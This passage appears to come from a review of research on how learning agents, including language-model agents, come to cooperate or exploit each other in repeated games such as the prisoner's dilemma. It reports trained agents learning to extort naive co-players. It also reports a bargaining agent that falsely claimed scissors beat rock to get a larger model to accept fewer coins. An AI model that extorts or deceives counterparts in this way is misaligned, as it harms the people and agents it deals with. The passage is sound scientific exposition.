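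A learning-aware agent needs experience with both naive learners and other learning-aware agents to learn to cooperate. Groups made up entirely of learning-aware agents couldn't escape mutual defection. These agents update only after a long series of games, so they never see a co-player learn during a series and have no evidence that retaliation could change anyone's policy. In a mixed group, mutual defection isn't an equilibrium. The agents see naive learners change during a series, which moves them from defection towards extortion. Playing against other learning-aware agents then moves them from extortion towards cooperation.

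The same two pressures explain when LOLA works. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from the co-player's actual policy. If the agent imagines only a few learning steps, the learner still behaves much like the real co-player, which is also trying to extort, so both pressures are present. If it imagines many steps, the learner no longer resembles the real co-player, and only the pressure towards extortion remains. Pairs of LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead earned little. Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy from a pair that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner, so the pair's low payoffs came from mutual extortion rather than unconditional defection.

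Their method also worked in a small video game in which two agents eat apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning takes time, so each agent prefers to leave it to the other, and each can freeze the other for a while. After training in a mixed group, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. Learning-aware agents trained only against naive learners got them to do most of the cleaning. Even so, the naive learners earned more than they did with co-players trained by the earlier methods.

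### Cooperation from varied co-players

All these methods need either a model of the co-player's updates or a division between agents that update often and those that update rarely. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) achieved cooperation without either.

Their agents were small recurrent networks that saw the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 2 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player whose five probabilities of cooperating were random numbers between 0 and 1. The agents could infer whom they were playing only from the moves.

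Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. Predictive policy improvement, which draws on the theory of embedded agents, trains a network to predict the course of a game, including the agent's own moves. The agent then favors moves that do well when the network simulates the next 15 rounds. The other algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is an ordinary independent learner.

With both algorithms, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one feature of the training at a time:

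| Training | Result between learning agents |
| --- | --- |
| Half random players, half learning agents, no labels | Cooperation |
| The same mix, but with labels identifying the co-player | Defection |
| Learning agents only | Defection |

The labels gave an agent the exact probabilities of each random player and marked the other learning agents as such.

The A2C result bears most directly on whether agents that treat their environment as fixed must fail to cooperate. These agents had the same kind of objective as the independent learners that usually defect, and they also defected when they trained only against each other. Training with varied, unlabeled co-players led them to cooperate instead.

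The random players made the agents adaptable, but they didn't teach cooperation by example. The agents mostly defected against random players that didn't reciprocate. An agent that might meet any of countless strategies has to work out during the game which one it faces and then choose a good response. In effect, it learns within the game while its network's weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning.

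When an agent learns during a game, its co-player can influence that learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the co-player for this influence because the payoffs arrive before the game ends. The co-player still treats the agent's policy as fixed, but that policy includes a way of learning.

To test this explanation, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against random players and confirmed that it found the best reply to various fixed strategies during a game. Then they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 points a round with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with A2C. Finally, they trained two of the extortioners against each other, and both agents became more cooperative, both within each game and over training. With A2C, however, some of these pairs later returned to defecting.

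This explanation also accounts for the effect of the labels. An agent that can tell its co-player's strategy from a label doesn't need to infer it from the moves, so it doesn't become adaptable. Two such agents can't influence each other during a game, and they learn to defect, as untrained pairs usually do.

### Help that the co-player can't see

Influencing what another agent learns is harder when that agent can't observe what the first one did. Malenfant and Richards (2026) study such a case in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents move around a grid with two locked doors and a single key. Each gets 0.5 points for opening its own door, and if both doors open, each gets another point. For both doors to open, the first agent to use the key must then drop it. But an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it and left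 it behind, so leaving it is a hidden gift.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, several of them designed for cooperative teams, and all nine opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Telling the agents which doors were open and whether they held the key didn't help. When the agents also had a record of their own last action, the team algorithms still failed, but simple policy gradient agents began to succeed because they could then connect the later reward with having dropped the key.

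The agents in this task have no conflict of interest, so temptation can't explain the failure. Cooperation is difficult because dropping the key brings a reward only if the other agent has learned to use it, so the value of the gift depends on the other agent's current policy. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the policy gradient that accounts for this dependence. Unlike LOLA, the correction doesn't require access to the other agent's policy, but the agent must know which part of its reward came from the joint success. With the correction, the policy gradient agents learned to leave the key more reliably.

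### Shaping language models

Researchers have recently adapted both approaches to language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used a method like M-FOS on pairs of small Gemma models with about two billion parameters. In each pair, one model updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

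Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and got 1 point each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper got 3.96 points and the learner got 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner more information about past rounds, it didn't learn to exploit its co-player this way, so the shaper's advantage came from training across its co-player's updates.

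The same method helped both models in a stag hunt. Two ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, but pairs with a shaper always settled on stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper brought about mutual cooperation only when the experimenters changed its payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used Advantage Alignment, a descendant of LOLA that avoids second derivatives. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the agent's average play in that situation. Let A₁(t) be the advantage to the agent of what happened in round t and A₂(t) the advantage to its co-player. Ordinary training gives the agent's move a credit of A₁(t). Advantage Alignment gives it

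A₁(t) + βδ A₂(t) [δA₁(t − 1) + δ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets is positive if the agent has recently done better than average, and moves that help the co-player then earn extra credit. If the agent has recently done worse than average, the sum is negative and moves that hurt the co-player earn extra credit. The rule thus trains the agent to reciprocate.

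Piche and colleagues first trained several families of language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them became greedy, including models that had cooperated fairly often beforehand. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 2.96 points a round against itself in the prisoner's dilemma when trained with Advantage Alignment, compared with 1.0 when trained without the extra term that method adds.

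Piche and colleagues also tested whether a new agent could learn to exploit a frozen one. In a bargaining game, two models each hold rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth more to the one with the winning hand. The new agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run with little reasoning. The new agent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Against a frozen model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate instead.

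The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train a model from another family failed. Training also requires access to both agents' rewards, although the finished model doesn't.

### Small games, training mixes and exploitation

Most of this evidence comes from games with two players and two moves. Coins, the river game and Piche and colleagues' bargaining games are more complex, but still have only two players. In a large group, each agent has less influence on what any other learns, and retaliation against one defector may also hurt bystanders. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment as suitable for more than two agents and complicated environments. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method for influencing what co-players believe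 instead of how they update their policies. The method improved behavior in controlled games, but its results in games with hidden roles were sensitive to the details of training.

Dependence on the training mix seems a more serious problem than the size of the games. The evidence that varied co-players lead to cooperation comes from one mix, in which half of the games were against random players. Other kinds of variety may not work. When Piche and colleagues trained models against a collection of their own earlier versions without the extra term, every run still became greedy, presumably because those versions were too similar for an agent to benefit from working out which one it was facing.

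The result with labels is also a concern, because AI agents in a market will often know which company's agent they are dealing with. But a company name reveals much less than the labels in the experiment, which gave a random player's exact strategy, so agents would still have to infer something about each other's strategies. Weis and colleagues tested only full information and no information, and cooperation may survive when agents have partial information.

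The strongest reason for caution is that agents learn to cooperate by first learning to exploit. Two equally capable shapers can push each other towards cooperation, but a capable shaper that meets a simpler learner has no selfish reason to stop at a fair division. M-FOS took most of the gains when playing against LOLA, and Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper left its co-player with a tenth of the payoff from mutual defection. Even Piche and colleagues' reciprocating models took more than an equal share from partners that always cooperated.

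If an agent's weights never change, a co-player cannot shape it over many training updates. But language models also adapt within a conversation, which is why Weis and colleagues' agent was open to extortion even though its weights were frozen. To resist extortion, an agent would sometimes have to turn down a poor deal to get a fairer one later, which a naive learner never does.

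## Agents that predict themselves together with others

When two LOLA agents interact, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. An agent could instead assume that it faces a LOLA agent, but if the co-player does the same, that assumption is wrong too. Adding more levels of "I predict that you predict that I predict" doesn't solve the problem, because an equally capable co-player always reasons one level beyond the agent's model of it.

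### Learning to predict a co-player

Players can avoid this regress by learning from what they see instead of reasoning it all out. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study players who know their own payoffs and start an endless repeated game with beliefs about which policies the others might be using. After each round, each player updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, giving more probability to policies that made the latest moves likely and less to those that didn't. It always plays the best reply to its current beliefs.

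The main condition is that these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which Kalai and Lehrer define as giving some positive probability to the policy the co-player actually uses. Even a small probability is enough. For example, a player might give tit-for-tat a 1% chance and otherwise expect random moves. If the co-player then moves exactly as tit-for-tat would for ten rounds, that chance rises to 91%, because random moves would match tit-for-tat for that long only once in 1,024 times. But if the player gives a policy zero probability at the start, no number of matching moves can raise it.

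If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players' predictions eventually become accurate and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, though not necessarily a cooperative one. If two players are each confident enough that the other will always defect, both will defect. Their predictions become accurate only for situations that actually arise, so neither finds out how the other would have responded to cooperation.

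The grain of truth is also harder to secure than it looks. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each player thinks the other is equally likely to play always-cooperate or grim trigger. Constant defection earns 50 against always-cooperate and 14 against grim trigger, an average of 32, while constant cooperation earns 30 against either. So both players always defect, which neither had thought possible. Adding always-defect to each player's list of possible strategies solves the problem in this case. But in general, a longer list changes a player's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may again be missing from the other player's list.

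In some games, players whose policies involve no randomness cannot all predict each other correctly and play their best replies. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's choice, both would win every round, which is impossible. The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that a similar problem arises in a large class of repeated games. If the players consider a rich enough variety of policies possible, their own best replies fall outside that set.

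### Agents that count themselves as part of the world

Kalai and Lehrer's players are "decoupled" agents, a term from Meulemans and colleagues' 2025 work on embedded agents. A decoupled agent treats its own policy as outside the world it is learning about and revises its beliefs only after observations. Each of an embedded agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including the agent's own behavior. The agent uses one model to predict both what it will see and what it will do, and it revises its beliefs after its own actions as well as its observations.

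To choose a move, the agent considers each option in turn. It supposes that it has made that move, updates its hypotheses as if it had just learned this, and predicts the rest of the game. Then it picks the move with the highest expected total.

The agent can learn about a co-player from its own move only if its hypotheses connect the two, for instance if it thinks the co-player is likely to run the same program. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent whose initial beliefs contain no such connections behaves exactly like a decoupled agent, even though it predicts itself. They expect real connections between agents to be common, because developers build many AI agents from the same underlying model, and separately built agents may arrive at similar solutions to similar problems.

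### One round against a near-copy

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and expects its co-player to make the same choice as it does with probability q. If it cooperates, it gets 3 when the choices match and 0 when they don't, so it expects 3q. If it defects, it gets 1 when they match and 5 when they don't, so it expects 5(1 − q) + q. Cooperation is at least as good when

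3q ≥ 5(1 − q) + q, that is, 7q ≥ 5, that is, q ≥ 5/7.

| Chance that the choices match | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 71.4% (5/7) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 100% (exact copy) | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The co-player doesn't have to be an exact copy of the agent, or even more likely than not to be one. If it is a copy with probability 3/7 and otherwise chooses by tossing a coin, it matches the agent's choice with probability 5/7.

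A high rate of agreement isn't enough by itself, however. Two agents that each cooperate 95% of the time, for unrelated reasons, will agree about 90% of the time, but neither can infer anything about the other's move from its own. The calculation holds only if the chance of a match is q whichever move the agent makes. If the agent thinks its co-player would cooperate more than half the time when the agent defects, defection has the higher expected payoff, whatever the co-player would do when the agent cooperates.

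### Evidence or effect

This calculation is valid under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. The agent's move has no effect on the co-player's, so a causal reasoner assigns the same probability c to the co-player's cooperation for both options. It then expects 3c from cooperating and 1 + 4c from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + c, even if the co-player is an exact copy.

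The best argument for the causal view involves a hypothetical friend of the agent who can see which move the co-player has already made. Whatever the friend sees, they hope the agent will defect, because defecting gets the agent 5 instead of 3 if the co-player has cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if it has defected. The agent can work out what the friend would advise without knowing what the friend has seen, so cooperating seems perverse.

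The best argument for evidential reasoning is that it gets better results. When agents play against their own copies, evidential reasoners get a payoff of 3 and causal reasoners get 1. Causal reasoners can foresee this, but they reply that the evidential reasoners were just lucky to be paired with cooperators, and that anyone paired with a cooperator would do even better by defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues argue for evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory treats an action as an intervention from outside the system, which they consider correct for an agent that is separate from the world it models. But an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the world it models. If the agent ignores what its deliberation reveals about similar agents, it will predict them less accurately.

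A causal theorist can grant this and still object that accurate prediction doesn't settle what to do. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a craving to smoke and cancer. Taking up smoking would be evidence of having the gene, but refraining wouldn't protect anyone from cancer. Evidentialists usually answer that people who notice the craving already have this evidence, so smoking adds nothing to it.

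Meulemans and colleagues also have a practical reason for choosing evidential reasoning. Today's prediction models estimate what is likely to follow a given action, which is what evidential reasoning needs, and they don't easily represent interventions. This may be a reason to expect AI systems to reason evidentially, but it doesn't show that they should.

The two theories lead to the same choice of which program to build. A developer who chooses the program that both copies will run causes both of their moves, so under causal decision theory, too, the developer should make them cooperate. The theories differ on what an agent should do once it is running.

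### Working out that the co-player is a copy

Agents usually won't know in advance how similar they are. Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which two identical embedded agents discover how similar they are while playing. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The agents remember the whole history but care only about the current round, so retaliation can't give them a reason to cooperate.

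Each agent initially assigns probability α to its co-player being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes the co-player's policy was drawn independently from the same range of policies as its own. With these payoffs, the co-player's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 2 and the agent's own cooperation lowers it by 1, so the agent cooperates once it thinks the co-player is more likely than not to be a copy.

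Suppose α is 10%. Both agents begin by defecting, and since they are identical, they always make the same move. Each match is evidence that they are copies. If m is the probability that an independently drawn policy would have defected in every round so far, the probability of a copy is now

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

This exceeds one half when m is below 1/9. Suppose that 5% of the policies in the range always defect and the rest defect with probability one half in each early round. Then four rounds of mutual defection lower m to 0.109 and raise the probability of a copy to 50.4%, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

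If α were 4%, they would defect forever. A copy and an always-defect opponent are equally likely to produce a long run of defections, so the probability of a copy would never rise above 45%. The result therefore depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because their idealised agents give more weight to shorter descriptions, and a universe with two identical agents can be described in about half the length needed for one with two different agents of similar complexity.

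A decoupled agent, which treats its co-player as part of the environment, can also cooperate because of a false belief. If it doesn't know the rules of the game, it may consider the hypothesis that the environment copies whatever move it makes. When two identical agents of this kind play each other, their moves match round after round, and both become confident in the hypothesis. Each then cooperates because it thinks its own cooperation causes the other's. This can happen even in a dilemma where only the current round counts, provided the agents hold this false belief.

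### Hypotheses that contain the agent itself

In this example, the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth because both agents end up with simple policies that were already on their lists. A general-purpose agent needs a much longer list, which brings back the difficulty that Nachbar identified. The standard idealised agent, AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. But no computer program can simulate AIXI, so an environment containing a second AIXI agent isn't on the first agent's list.

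One solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A program can query whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is greater than p. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either answer would then be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. In this case it answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is false.

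Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that a consistent oracle of this kind exists, and later work used it to give decoupled agents a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to embedded agents and construct an alternative oracle that answers questions about the agents' shared prediction model. With either oracle, agents can consider every computable universe as well as universes that contain agents like themselves. They don't have to work through the regress, because the oracle's answers already account for every agent's use of it.

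No computer could run these agents. They also all consult the same oracle, which gives them what Meulemans and colleagues call "precomputed consistency", something separately developed AI systems would lack.

The agents eventually come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected with other agents' choices, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. When agents see different things, the version that applies also allows for correlations between their private histories. For example, two agents may each believe that the other will cooperate if and only if it does so itself. Both then cooperate, as each expected.

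But this equilibrium concept rules out very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, any combination of deterministic policies is an equilibrium under some set of beliefs. An agent may believe that any change in its behavior would be disastrous, and so never try the change that would prove it wrong. Embedded agents may also avoid such changes because they treat a departure from their usual policy as evidence that they live in a bad universe. Deliberate exploration could correct these beliefs, but random experiments can do irreversible damage.

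### Seeing only how alike two agents are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how cooperation can arise in a single round without evidential reasoning. Two people or firms each submit a policy to play for them. Before moving, each policy sees one number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. Changing the policy you submit has an ordinary causal effect, because it changes the number the other policy sees.

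In the simplest example, each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two policies' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. The payoffs are 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The distance is now 0.1, so its policy defects whenever the random amount is above 0.8, which is 20% of the time. The other policy defects when its random amount is above 0.9, which is 10% of the time. Each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3. On average, the player that lowered its threshold therefore gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other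 player's, a net loss of 0.1. Any other change would also leave it worse off, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium depends on how sharply the measure responds to differences. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same change would raise the player's payoff from 3 to 3.08, so cooperation would need a measure that made the other policy defect more in response.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem for this setting. With a suitable measure of difference, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least the payoff the others could force it down to. Earlier researchers had found the same range of outcomes for programs that read each other's full source code. Any single measure supports far fewer outcomes. In a class of symmetric games that includes the prisoner's dilemma in this example, if the measure meets a few natural conditions,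 both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium unless another equilibrium is better for both. In the repeated game, payoffs can be unequal even when no other equilibrium is better for both.

Another experiment tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. To make cooperation a skill the networks had to learn, it replaced the two moves with complicated mathematical functions. A network cooperated to the extent that its output was close to one function and defected to the extent that it was close to the other. Full mutual cooperation gave each network a payoff of −1, and full mutual defection gave each −5. The networks took turns training, each improving its reply to the other's current policy without considering how the other would learn.

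In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. The best reply to a policy that cooperates with similar policies is to do the same, but the best reply to almost any other policy is to defect. Untrained networks therefore gain nothing by starting to cooperate with similar policies, just as untrained players of the repeated game gain nothing by starting to reciprocate.

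Oesterheld and colleagues then gave each network preliminary training against copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. Each network learned to cooperate with its copies and defect against the others. When pairs of these networks trained against each other, they cooperated almost fully at first but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

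The second stage of training was the same with and without the preliminary training, so the result supports the view that independent learners often fail because of where they start. But a network that can tell a copy from a random network may not recognise a capable exploiter that closely resembles it. LOLA also learned similarity-based cooperation in these experiments, though less reliably than the networks with preliminary training.

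### From idealised agents to language models

A language model acting as an agent predicts its own actions and their results as parts of one sequence, much as an embedded agent does. Meulemans and colleagues infer that embedded agents are a useful idealisation of such models, and suggest that agents built on the same model could coordinate with very little communication by recognising their similarity. Their paper supports this with proofs and worked examples, not experiments on language models.

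The theory has not yet been shown to apply to language models. Embedded agents update exactly by Bayes' rule over a single unbroken history, while language models learn through small weight adjustments from batches of separate sequences. It is an open problem whether that training can approximate the predictions the theory requires. A finite network's implicit hypotheses probably don't include an accurate description of itself and its co-players, so the convergence theorems wouldn't apply. When developers train a language model further by reinforcement learning, they usually treat its ability to predict as a starting point for the policy. The training then rewards whatever worked in the past, without using the model's predictions of how it and others will change.

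Planning only a fixed number of steps ahead makes an agent closer to practical systems, but it can keep the agent from reaching its best policy even in theory. Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which such an agent never settles on the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, although those beliefs contain a grain of truth.

The closest test so far is the experiment by Weis and colleagues, in which small networks that predicted their own moves learned to cooperate. Ordinary independent learners also learned to cooperate when given the same mix of co-players, so self-prediction can't have been essential. The games also lasted 100 rounds, so the networks could retaliate. Oesterheld and colleagues used games with only one round, but their networks received a measure of their similarity and didn't have to infer it.

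Neither experiment shows whether a language model would treat its own choice as evidence about a copy's choice. If it doesn't, similarity won't help it. If each copy reasons that defection is better whatever the other does, their choices will match perfectly, with q equal to 1, but they will all defect.

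## How language-model agents behave in repeated dilemmas

Language models first learn from human-written text, which contains a great deal about fairness and revenge and many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma. Their later training mostly rewards them on tasks in which no other agent reacts. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that public information about multi-agent training at the leading companies covers only one kind, in which a model learns to do parts of a job under another model's direction.

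A language model in a repeated game might therefore treat either its co-player's moves or its co-player's policy as fixed. It might also follow a habit from its training without comparing payoffs. Experimenters can't tell which from its cooperation rate, because a model that always cooperates with its own copy could be reciprocating or cooperating with everyone. They have to change the co-player or the stakes and see whether the model's behavior changes.

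### A fair share at any risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did both with one model from each of five companies. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they didn't contribute. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

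If each player contributes a fair share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − p), which is more than 20 when the risk p is below one half. The group therefore does best to contribute nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 units when it is above.

The models played against copies of themselves, first with a prompt that didn't state a goal and then with one saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered. Their average contributions were:

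| Model | No goal, no risk | No goal, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff, no risk | Own payoff, 10% risk | Own payoff, 90% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

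The first column is the most revealing. When there is no risk, a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody, so neither selfishness nor concern for the group can explain it. Four of the five models contributed anyway. Once the prompt gave them a goal, Claude Haiku and Gemini contributed almost nothing and Qwen much less than before, which suggests that these three hadn't been maximising their own payoff until then. Grok hardly changed. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to a fair share at high risk. (A very cautious player might pay a fair share at 10% risk. Human groups in the original version of this experiment never reached the target at that risk, and reached it in half of their games at 90%.)

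Some of the models (Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna) mostly identified the more profitable of two plans when asked separately, and they changed their answers as the risk changed. Their contributions, however, stayed almost the same.

### Reacting to partners without replying well

The models did respond to other players. Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners, who always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or followed the group's average. For every model except Grok, how much the fixed-amount partners gave explained 69–92% of the variation in the model's contributions, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. For a player that always chose the best reply, risk would have explained half of the variation.

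These reactions were simple. Claude Haiku and Gemini almost stopped contributing once the pool was full or the target was out of reach, while Qwen and Grok wasted another 8 to 16 units per game after that point. The models played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best reply happened to be contributing a fair share.

A strategy that works among copies of one model can fail when a different model joins the group. Six copies of Gemini always reached the contribution target. When Qwen replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the Gemini copies contributed exactly their fair shares, which left no surplus to cover the shortfall.

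*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) classifies models by how many steps of strategic reasoning they use. A level-1 player gives the best reply to someone who doesn't think strategically, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. The models' levels depended on their size and the type of game, and didn't change during play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a repeated game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. People usually learn to take turns, but GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. According to the survey, there is a gap between understanding co-players and acting on that understanding.

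The models can also retaliate, however. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes that earlier studies found trust hard to restore after a betrayal, among both language models and people.

### Strategies that compete under selection

Models that play move by move can miss basic patterns, such as a co-player copying their moves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, therefore asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt. One prompt described the game directly, another also asked the model to criticise and revise its first attempt, and the third began with a story, such as a trade negotiation.

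The strategies then competed in a Moran process with 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a new strategy with that attitude for every 1,000-round match. The process ran until only one attitude was left. In some simulations, each move had a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the strategy chose.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash), and ran each simulation 500 times instead of 100. The aggressive attitude took over in the following shares of runs, depending on the model and prompt:

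| Starting population | Expected by chance | Willis and colleagues' two models | Four newer models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 agents of each kind | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4 of each, with mistakes | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other kind | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8 aggressive, with mistakes | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

In games without mistakes, the aggressive attitude did worse than chance in every case. When the starting population was balanced, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of newer model and prompt, and the neutral attitude did in the other two. These two attitudes differ little, since agents with either one usually start by cooperating and then play something like tit-for-tat.

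A later study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested four Chinese models and had one outside model translate all their strategies into code. Cooperation led in 6 of 12 combinations, but in 9 of 12 when a different model translated them, so the exact count means little. Aggression was at a disadvantage under both translators.

When ChatGPT-4o wrote strategies from the direct prompt, two cooperative players earned 3.00 points a round each and two aggressive players earned 1.81 each. When the two kinds met, the aggressive player earned 2.09 and the cooperative one 1.55. In a large population of only these two kinds, cooperation would spread if cooperative players made up more than about 22% of players at the start. With the newer models and the same prompt, cooperative strategies earned more than aggressive ones even against aggressive co-players, because aggressive strategies sometimes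 returned cooperation, while two aggressive players usually lowered each other's payoffs.

Mistakes weaken this advantage because a co-player can't be sure whether a defection was deliberate. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies played each other, mistakes lowered their scores from almost 3 points a round to about 2. With mistakes, they scored about 2.5 if the model had first planned for a real-world story, perhaps because the story made accidents easier to imagine.

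Revision can also favor aggressive strategies. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones took over balanced populations in 23% of runs, compared with 2% without revision.

### Why larger groups did worse

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, also led by Willis, seems to contradict these results. Its first version, from February 2026, concluded that newer models tend to make societies worse off when agents put individual gain first. Six models wrote "collective" and "exploitative" strategies for three group dilemmas lasting 20 rounds. The strategies then competed in a simulated population of users, who copied other users with better results.

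In a public goods game that doubled all contributions, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the exploitative instruction was the most common choice at the end of all 100 simulations, whether groups had 4 members or 64. The population achieved 20% of the possible gain from cooperation in groups of 4 and 12% in groups of 64. Agents with the collective instruction won only in groups of 4 in a game about harvesting a shared resource.

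Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the method of selection or the size of the population explains the disagreement. Population size seems unlikely, since larger populations usually favor generosity over extortion. The number of players in each game is a better candidate. In a pair, a cooperator can retaliate against the agent that exploited it, but in a group of 64, withholding a contribution punishes everybody. A free-rider in that group also earns 1 unit more than each contributor in every round. For each unit contributed, a contributor gets back half in a group of 4 but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. The group games were also short and had a known end, which left little time for an agent to benefit from retaliating.

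Strategies that consistently defect can do badly in pairs but well in groups. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, and in pairs they earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies also defected very consistently, but they beat all the others in the public goods game.

This also casts doubt on whether newer models are less cooperative by nature. They look worse in comparisons between groups where most users asked for exploitation. Mistral 7b, one of the older models, wrote nearly the same strategies whichever instruction it received. A model that follows instructions more faithfully will do more damage when its users ask it to exploit others, but may do more good when they don't. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model whose collective strategies got the best possible result in the resource game at every group size.

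In Huynh and colleagues' simulations of selection, which model was favored also depended on how agents met. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favored Qwen, which contributed slightly less than its partners. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models had been chosen at random. When groups formed at random from a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favored Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share.

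### Reasoning and free-riding

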